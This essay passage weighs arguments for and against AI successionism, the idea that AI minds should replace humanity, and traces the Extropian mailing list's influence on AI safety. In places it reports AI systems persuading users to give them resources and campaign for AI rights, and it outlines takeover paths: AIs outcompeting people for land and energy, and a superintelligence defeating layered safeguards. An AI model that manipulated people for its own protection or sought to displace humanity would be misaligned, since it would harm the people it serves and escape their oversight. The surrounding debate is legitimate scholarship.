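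The comparison with genre fiction doesn't settle whether a mind that enjoys nothing in particular has a good life, because readers who love different kinds of novels are still reading about something. But the objection shows that Alexander's list needs a defence. It is hard to see why a lack of music should disqualify successors who had close friendships.

### What do living people have a right to refuse?

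Alexander considered whether he would still object to successors that had everything on his list. He imagined a fleet of advanced aliens, conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. We might be able to stop them with a computer virus, and he bet that even Page would want us to try. He also didn't think it would have been racist of Native Americans to object to English colonists wiping them out. He argued that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that a more advanced invader has no right to override them.

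One critic thought this intuition was unreliable because it comes from a world of repeated conflicts, where resisting one invader discourages the next. He said that in a conflict that could never recur, a million people shouldn't use a weapon that would certainly kill ten million others for a 10 per cent chance of saving themselves, because it would save only 100,000 lives on average. He considered replacement by AI to be such a one-off event. Other readers answered that a known willingness to fight can prevent even a single attack if the attacker is good at predicting what the victims will do.

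The critic's example is a good argument against disproportionate defence, but people could avoid succession without killing anyone, by declining to build the successors. Few people think a couple wrongs the children it decides not to have, although someone who wants as much happiness as possible might still regret the trillions of happy minds that never came to exist.

Kulveit's main moral objections also concern whether living people consent. Most humans want their own children to inherit the future, and the main ways to bring about succession against their wishes are force and trickery. People also don't understand consciousness or value well enough to make an irreversible choice for everyone who might live later. Kulveit allows that a future humanity might decide to hand over to successors, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively.

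A reader sympathetic to AI successors found this unrealistic because machines are improving far faster than people. He noted that the world still has plenty of wars, even though the United Nations was founded in 1945. Another reader argued that humans will probably discover an easy way to destroy themselves with or without AI, so a powerful AI offers the best chance that any intelligence will survive in the solar system.

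This last argument depends on counting the survival of any intelligence as a success. Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving if nobody builds powerful AI. If somebody builds it, AI has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and people have a 20 per cent chance. Building the AI then makes sense for someone who wants intelligence to last, whatever it feels or values, but not for someone who wants people to last. The argument also leaves out other ways to make people safer, such as controlling the dangerous discoveries.

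Succession might also happen without force. One writer imagined future people who know an AI so compassionate and poetic that they would rather have it carry on in their place than have children. If each person chose this freely, Alexander's objection about rights would not apply. But Kulveit warns against mistaking skill at persuasion for moral progress. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and later systems will be better at it, so people could agree to be replaced because an AI charmed them.

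Property rights wouldn't protect everyone who refused either. If machines earned more than people, they could buy up land and energy until few humans could afford any, without stealing anything. Alexander said he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. A person who couldn't afford to raise a family in such an economy might reasonably doubt that the absence of force is enough.

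The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave the harshest reply to Page and Sutton. He told Jacobin that what they want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he personally thought it should be a crime. A ban on attempting succession is easier to defend than a ban on arguing for it, which would be hard to justify. People may likewise discuss a dangerous experiment without having the right to perform it on their neighbours.

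### May people prefer their own kind?

The objections so far don't depend on any special fondness for humans. Erik Hoel defends that fondness in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He thinks the future has moral worth for us only if we find it recognisably human, and he treats this as a basic principle that needs no support. He argues that we lose the ability to judge civilisations as they become less like ours. For example, he asks what murder could mean to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself.

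Hoel is right that some of our moral rules would need rethinking, but a future can have worth even if we can't judge it. A medieval peasant would have struggled to judge modern life, but that doesn't make us any less happy.

A milder partiality is easier to defend. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not take a stranger's kidney because her child needs one. People might likewise be entitled to refuse to create their own replacements, but not to be cruel to AIs that already exist. Page's charge would be fair against someone who ignored an AI's suffering because of what it was made of, but less fair against someone who takes that suffering into account and still doesn't want their family to die out.

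Those who appeal to kinship can answer that AIs would be family too. One of Alexander's readers asked whether you would care about the future of an adopted child, a child you built from electronic parts, or a robot with a copy of your own mind. He also imagined an author whose child had disappointed him in every way but whose books had changed strangers' lives, and asked which the author would feel more like a parent to. These questions show that parental love doesn't require shared genes. But parents who adopt don't expect the new child to drive out the others, and although most parents hope their children will outlive them, they don't want to be killed by them.

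Sutton's comparison has another weakness. Parents can let children find their own way partly because children are born with much the same capacity for sympathy as everyone else and have usually spent years living among people who punish cruelty. An AI could read everything its makers wrote and share none of their concerns.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines, so that the successors would be us. Alexander thought this would not happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a strong human with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expected that brains and AIs could merge only after a similar period had ended, when merging would leave a few rich people slightly less far behind the AIs.

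Another reader, who did not plan to have children, said he felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since he expected neither to share his values. When someone asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and a robot, he answered that today's robots are not generally better than babies, and that he didn't believe the robots were conscious. So consciousness still mattered to him, even though he cared little about kinship.

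People can be open to new kinds of mind and still care which ones exist. One critic compared successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and smell better. A reader objected that it is easy to imagine a much better forest, with trees the size of redwoods, handholds for climbing and no ticks. The reader would be delighted if such a forest existed somewhere, but wouldn't replace every forest with it, because variety is valuable too.

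The same answer applies to minds. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that left the Earth to humans would give up almost nothing. An AI that refused even this would not seem very worthy. But it might be more likely to win, because ruthless competitors don't leave resources unused. On this point, someone who wants worthy successors has to disagree with someone who trusts competition.

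The same critic singled out Faggella, who uses the word "potentia" for what he hopes will expand. The critic thought the word only hid the problem with earlier candidates such as complexity, which random noise can maximise. A reader defended Faggella, taking potentia to mean life becoming more complex in a way that respects human individuality, rather than a quantity to push as high as possible. The reader thought Faggella was questioning whether humans must stay in charge, without assuming that AIs should take over. He also feared that people who refused to discuss the question might keep control and make AIs suffer enormously.

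That is a reasonable case for having the discussion, and for protecting AIs that might suffer, but it seems too gentle as an interpretation of Faggella. Kulveit quotes him calling a future of only "dumb apes forever" a "dumbass ending", and describing a successor as far above man as man is above rodents. If pursuing potentia really does include respect for individual humans, they would have to agree before anyone replaced them.

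### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit was more interested in why people come to believe succession would be good than in whether it would be. The explanation starts from the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could kill everyone, yet they work to make it more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will surpass human achievements, frightened of extinction, and anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. They have grown up believing that technological progress makes life better.

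An idea that relieves this discomfort has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves it because AI developers who believe it can see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead. Kulveit lists older ideas that people could combine to form it, such as disgust at human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to other races and species, and the Italian Futurists' admiration for speed and strength. AI systems may also help spread it, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect it and spread its ideas.

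This account can't show that successionism is false, because a comforting belief can be true. A nervous passenger may believe the plane will land safely mainly because the thought calms him, and he is almost certainly right. Kulveit accepted this. He said at the outset that the essay would not examine whether such beliefs were true, and he put the arguments against succession in an appendix.

The account can weaken the evidence from other people's agreement, but it doesn't change the strength of the arguments themselves. If AI researchers would be three times as likely to accept succession when the arguments for it were good as when they were bad, their acceptance would triple the odds that the arguments were good. If the belief is so comforting that they would accept it equally often either way, their acceptance is not evidence that the arguments are good.

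Belief in AI risk can be explained in the same way. One reader recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. Another wondered whether his own high estimate of the risk was comforting, since a nearly certain disaster wouldn't be his fault. Kulveit replied that successionism especially needs explaining because it doesn't help people to predict or do anything, almost no philosophers endorse it, and people with some training in philosophy see clear mistakes in the usual arguments. Those mistakes, if real, would count against successionism directly.

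The explanation is also uncertain. One reader thought most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness that the belief is supposed to relieve, because they had always assumed progress was good. Interviews could help settle this by showing whether people felt distressed before they changed their minds.

In a later post, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit considers beliefs that destroy the people who hold them. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy, and tens of thousands starved. Kulveit argues that there is more than enough reason for none of the post's readers to believe such prophecies, and that cultural evolution running on AI would threaten humanity's existence. Until now every idea has needed living people to carry it, so ideas that kill their believers have tended to die out. Machines could keep repeating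 an idea after its last human believer had died. Anyone who thinks winning shows worth would have to count that survival in the idea's favour.

### How many people want this?

Sigal Samuel's May 2026 report in Vox gives the most detailed view of successionists in person. The previous September, she attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. The audience applauded Faggella loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and humanity's spirit would live on in them.

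Samuel concluded that this is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence shows that at least one person at a leading AI company accepts human extinction, and that a sympathetic audience exists. It can't show how common the view is, because the organiser chose the guests. Some wanted to merge with machines and rejected the successionist label. Others attended to argue against the view, including Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella told him the event was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

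About two dozen people went for drinks. Even if all of them worked in AI and wanted machines to replace us, that would require only one in 800 researchers in an industry of 20,000 to hold the view. A small number of believers can matter a great deal if they run laboratories or advise governments, but Samuel's report doesn't show how many do.

Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, formed a different impression after three weeks in San Francisco. She had overheard people say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she didn't think this view was common. She more often met people who favoured "handover", in which humans survive but let an AI direct their future. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one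 observer's estimate, and it doesn't measure how many people accept extinction.

Émile Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that counting only successionists makes the problem look smaller than it is. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AIs but want posthumans to take over from our biological species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Such posthumans would have the kinship that an unrelated AI lacks. But people who did not want to be transformed, or couldn't afford it, would still face successors they had never agreed to.

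The American public seems to want none of these futures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey of slightly more than 2,000 adults by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, in which 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. These questions concerned worlds that still had people in them. The answers don't show that succession would be bad, and opinions may change as people get to know more capable machines. But if succession would be acceptable only with the consent of the people it replaced, it lacks that consent now.

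## How far did the growth view shape AI safety?

Several founders of AI safety spent years on the same mailing list as the Extropians, who wanted intelligence and complexity to keep growing. People on a list can influence each other in different ways. They may meet future colleagues, pick up new questions, adopt each other's answers, or work out their own views by arguing against those answers. Some writers have nonetheless credited the Extropians with most of what followed, or blamed them for it.

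Hanson's paper on the race to colonise the stars led to nearly all of these. In it, Hanson thanked 26 people for their comments, including Bostrom, Wei Dai, Finney, Sandberg and Szabo. Bostrom took up Hanson's question and model in 2004, but concluded that only a common authority could protect the "cosmic commons" of Hanson's title. Hanson rejects that conclusion.

### People who read each other's drafts

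There is good evidence that the list brought people together. Bostrom joined it in 1995 and learned there about AI, uploading and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later). In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association because they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism than the list usually offered. But some of the friendships were older. Hanson met Drexler in 1984, seven years before the list began.

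The people Hanson thanked in his acknowledgements had read his draft but didn't necessarily agree with it. Dai, for example, had argued with him at length about property rights in space. Hanson also thanked people outside the Extropian circle, such as Dan Werthimer, who searches for signals from alien civilisations, and the participants in an economics seminar in West Virginia.

The list's contacts probably mattered most in starting organisations. In 1970, I. J. Good proposed an association to study the implications of superintelligent machines, hoping for a thorough discussion by 1980. Nobody founded anything of the kind until the Extropians organised in the early 1990s and Yudkowsky started his institute in 2000. He first discussed the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group whose circle overlapped with the Extropians'.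 Good had published the main arguments decades earlier, but he had no group of people ready to give up their careers or money for them.

### Questions that were already old

Most of the questions about dangerous machines were older than the list. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which stops in 1993, gives early versions of many ideas that people from the list later made their own:

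| Idea | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could displace humanity | Samuel Butler (1863) | Yudkowsky's "Powers", who might use us for spare atoms (1996) |
| A rule to protect people could ruin their lives | Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) | Yudkowsky's warning about a rigid definition of "human" (1998) |
| Self-improving machines need the aim of serving people | Good (1959) | Yudkowsky's Friendly AI (2001) |
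| A race to build AI could end in a single world authority | D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) | Bostrom's singleton (2005) |
| We could build a superintelligence first and let it work out ethics | Good (1982) | Yudkowsky's theory of goals (1996) |

In Williamson's story, robots ordered to guard people from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise those who resist. Butler wanted people to destroy every machine before it was too late.

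The table shows that the later writers were not the first to express these ideas, but it doesn't show that they had read the earlier writers. Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas had developed gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person. When a reader complained that he had left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for examples of anyone who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the reader gave none.

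At least one line of influence can be traced without the list. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) notes that Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity drew heavily on the statistician Good. Yudkowsky decided to devote his life to the Singularity when he read page 47 of a book of Vinge's stories. He had therefore already taken much of his subject from science fiction and Good's essays.

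Economics and decision theory supplied many of the methods. Hanson built his model of the race on economic theory and cited economists who had already used selection effects to explain people's preferences. Burden and colleagues describe a wider change in the 2000s, when writers on AI risk began to treat an AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. AI researchers in general were doing the same.

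Burden and colleagues go straight from Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the founding of Yudkowsky's institute in 2000. They skip the years when Yudkowsky tried out his ideas on the list and Bostrom criticized them, though that makes sense in a history of published arguments.

### What they adopted and what they rejected

The best-documented case of the list prompting work on AI safety began after Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay in 1998. Yudkowsky thought More's comments underestimated how different an AI would be from a human being, so he started a document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. By 2000 it had grown into a long account of how an AI might improve itself and whether it would be friendly. Yudkowsky was objecting to More's idea of what AI would be like, and More's enthusiasm for growth had little to do with the objection.

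Yudkowsky's loss of faith in superintelligence wasn't mainly a reaction against the growth view. He had never trusted competition, and in 1982 Good had suggested leaving ethics to the machine, independently of the Extropians. Bostrom's 2004 essay and Michael Wilson's messages on SL4 are much better examples of such a reaction, since both argued directly against letting selection decide what survives. By 2009 Yudkowsky was also answering people who were content to leave the future unguided.

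AI safety also kept some of the Extropians' hopes. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, by 2001 he was writing about "existential risks" that could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. Torres points out in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Bostrom first defined these risks in transhumanist terms and added utilitarian considerations about a year later. Writers now usually count a permanently stunted future as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction, so the term might cover a future in which ten million contented people stay on one planet for a million years.

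Bostrom shared the Extropians' belief that staying small would be a terrible loss, and people who don't share it may find some of AI safety's priorities strange. But he didn't support the competitive-growth view, because he wanted a large future full of lives worth living and feared one without them.

### What the archive could test

Historians have mostly relied on memories and a few famous messages. Boyd Kane's archive, described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, now lets them study about 256,000 messages from twenty years. It groups messages on similar subjects, tags them by keyword and collects each author's contributions. It also restores replies to their original threads, so readers can see who was arguing with whom. The old messages were hard to find until 2012 because the site that held them blocked search engines. Dai then made a copy that could be indexed.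 Even Muehlhauser, who had collected the messages, wrote that everything before 1998 was private. After a reader found messages from 1996 and 1997, he admitted that he had probably got the year wrong.

A researcher could estimate how common the competitive-growth view was by choosing 400 authors at random from the archive and reading several messages by each. This would be better than sampling messages, because a few people wrote far more than everyone else. A random sample of 400 messages about the far future would give the share of messages that expressed the view to within about five percentage points. But if 20 of the 2,000 authors on the original list wrote half of the messages, and most of those 20 held the view, it would seem more common among the list's authors than it was.

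The threads could also show whether people changed their minds after particular arguments. It would support the claim of influence if Bostrom's worries about selection appeared only after his exchanges with Hanson, and count against it if he already expressed them when he arrived. A researcher could also look for the same ideas on other 1990s forums. If people who had never read the list made the same arguments at about the same time, the list probably mattered less than its admirers think.

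The data would need cleaning first. In the raw archive, a folder headed *Extropians* has dates from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because someone's computer had the wrong date. Cleaning would not recover the list's first five years, private emails, or the thoughts of people who read the list without writing to it. One member estimated that about a year and a half is also missing between the old list's archive and the new one's.

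### Histories by insiders and admirers

One blogger who read the list's messages from 1996 was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk they already contained. This is good evidence that the list discussed these ideas early, but weaker evidence that it caused today's debate, because people in both periods could have got their ideas from Good and Vinge.

The journalist Jon Evans makes a bolder claim. The subtitle of *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans, 2022) says that a teenage supergenius joined a mailing list, and that this "odd seed" led to effective altruism, the AI risk movement, several cults and the birth of Bitcoin. The teenager is Yudkowsky, and the claim is most convincing for AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, also owes a great deal to the philosopher Peter Singer's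 arguments about giving to the poor. The list members who worked on digital money were Finney, Dai and Szabo, and their work didn't depend on Yudkowsky. A guest on *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, went further than Evans and traced the whole modern story of AI risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) to the Extropians. This leaves out Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

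*The Future Is Extropian*, a 2025 essay by a former administrator of the list, makes a similar claim. According to a summary, it describes the list as a distributed research environment in which cryptographers, economists and philosophers tested each other's ideas, and credits the list's habits of blunt criticism and good faith. The author ran the list in 1996 and later worked with Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, so was in a position to know. But the essay also presents the author's own philosophy as continuing this tradition, and the summary raises the question of how much of the history is credit-claiming.

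All these histories have a selection effect because they start with people who became famous and look back to find them on the Extropian mailing list. Suppose that ten of 50 founders of AI safety had been Extropians. Describing only those ten would make the mailing list seem like the origin of the field, although the other 40 had arrived by other routes. Nobody has yet published a count of how many founders had been Extropians.

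### Is it all one ideology?

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the most ambitious theory of the Extropians' influence. They grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a Singularity to transform the world, and cosmists hope to spread through the universe and redesign it. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning, often on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

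The central claim of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century British and American eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres based this on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and projects, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven movements share their origins and many of their members, expect either paradise or doom, hold discriminatory attitudes, especially about intelligence, and have enormous influence through rich supporters. They also argue that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organisations while they release systems that harm people now.

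Torres explained the historical part in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Extropians organised the first modern transhumanist movement, which later merged into the other movements in the acronym and passed on values such as "perpetual progress". On this account, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible belong to the same movement. Both groups envision a future of digital minds in space, and they differ mainly about how likely disaster is.

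The seven movements do overlap, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both belonged to or influenced most of them. One reader who disliked the eugenics charge being called a conspiracy theory pointed out that, apart from cosmism, the links between the movements are obvious. But Torres counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven as a "TESCREAList", and there are 120 ways to combine two or more of them. The label therefore covers both a person who gives to malaria charities and reads about biases on LessWrong and an Extropian who wants to become a posthuman and rebuild the galaxy.

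The label also hides the disagreement between growth and value preservation. Two people may both want to settle other galaxies, even though one would accept any successor that won and the other thinks most such successors would make the future worthless.

Intellectual ancestry alone does not establish the link to eugenics. Francis Galton founded eugenics and helped to invent statistical correlation, which people now use without sharing his aims. Evidence of present attitudes would matter more, and Gebru and Torres offer some. Torres found a racist message that Bostrom had sent to the list in the 1990s, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has apologised for the message, though Torres complains that he did not withdraw the claim. The message is evidence about only one member, but a study of the archive could show how often others wrote such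 things and whether anybody objected.

Gebru and Torres don't claim that everyone involved shares all these beliefs. Globaia, which summarises their data, notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these movements. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan says Torres has been less careful elsewhere. Brennan agrees that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that Yudkowsky shares with his opponents, such as that AI will largely determine the future. But these shared assumptions don't make them one movement, just as a belief in elections doesn't make Republicans and Democrats one party. Brennan adds that Torres and Yudkowsky both want a moratorium on AI research, despite their very different philosophies.

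James Hughes, who runs a technology ethics institute, and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In an article that Bungacast invited them to discuss on *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they accused the theory of treating a complicated set of philosophies as a Silicon Valley elite's plot. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects those philosophies without giving up hope in technology. Another critic used Gebru and Torres's method against them, tracing their complaints about utopian thinking to theological arguments of the early and mid-twentieth century. Embarrassing origins no more refute transhumanism than they refute those complaints.

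### The debate resumes

More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky recently debated AI online with Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported on the video in January. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximiser, the example that Bostrom made famous, and the archive might help settle who did.

Max More stressed the danger of not building AGI, saying that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AGI could help. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001, citing 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. Even if AGI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points would save more of the eight billion people now alive than it would lose. The disagreement between More and Yudkowsky could therefore be mainly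 about how dangerous AGI is and how much a delay would help.

Yudkowsky now thinks that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. He called Friendly AI a failed project, because developers can't see how today's models work inside. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke its rules. He would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war.

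The others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. If four safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past them all. But a superintelligence would look for attacks that get past every layer, so the failures might not be independent. The debaters also discussed a "technological immune system" of vaccines and defensive software. This is close to More's old preference for order without a central planner, and Yudkowsky's treaty is close to the common authority that Bostrom thought might be necessary. The debaters disagreed about whether people could keep up by enhancing their brains or merging with AI, which Yudkowsky doubted.

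In Mindplex's account, none of the four said that the winners' values don't matter. More's argument was about saving people who are alive now, so someone who wants human values to last could accept it if the risks were low enough. The reporter, who openly sides with the transhumanists, came closer to the growth view. He said the future belongs to superintelligent AI and misalignment may be "one of the engines of progress". He also wanted people to treat AIs as our "mind children", Moravec's phrase, and live peacefully with them. Vita-More told the other three that even they, all good people who had known each other for decades, were not aligned. But none of the four was powerful enough to take everything from the others.
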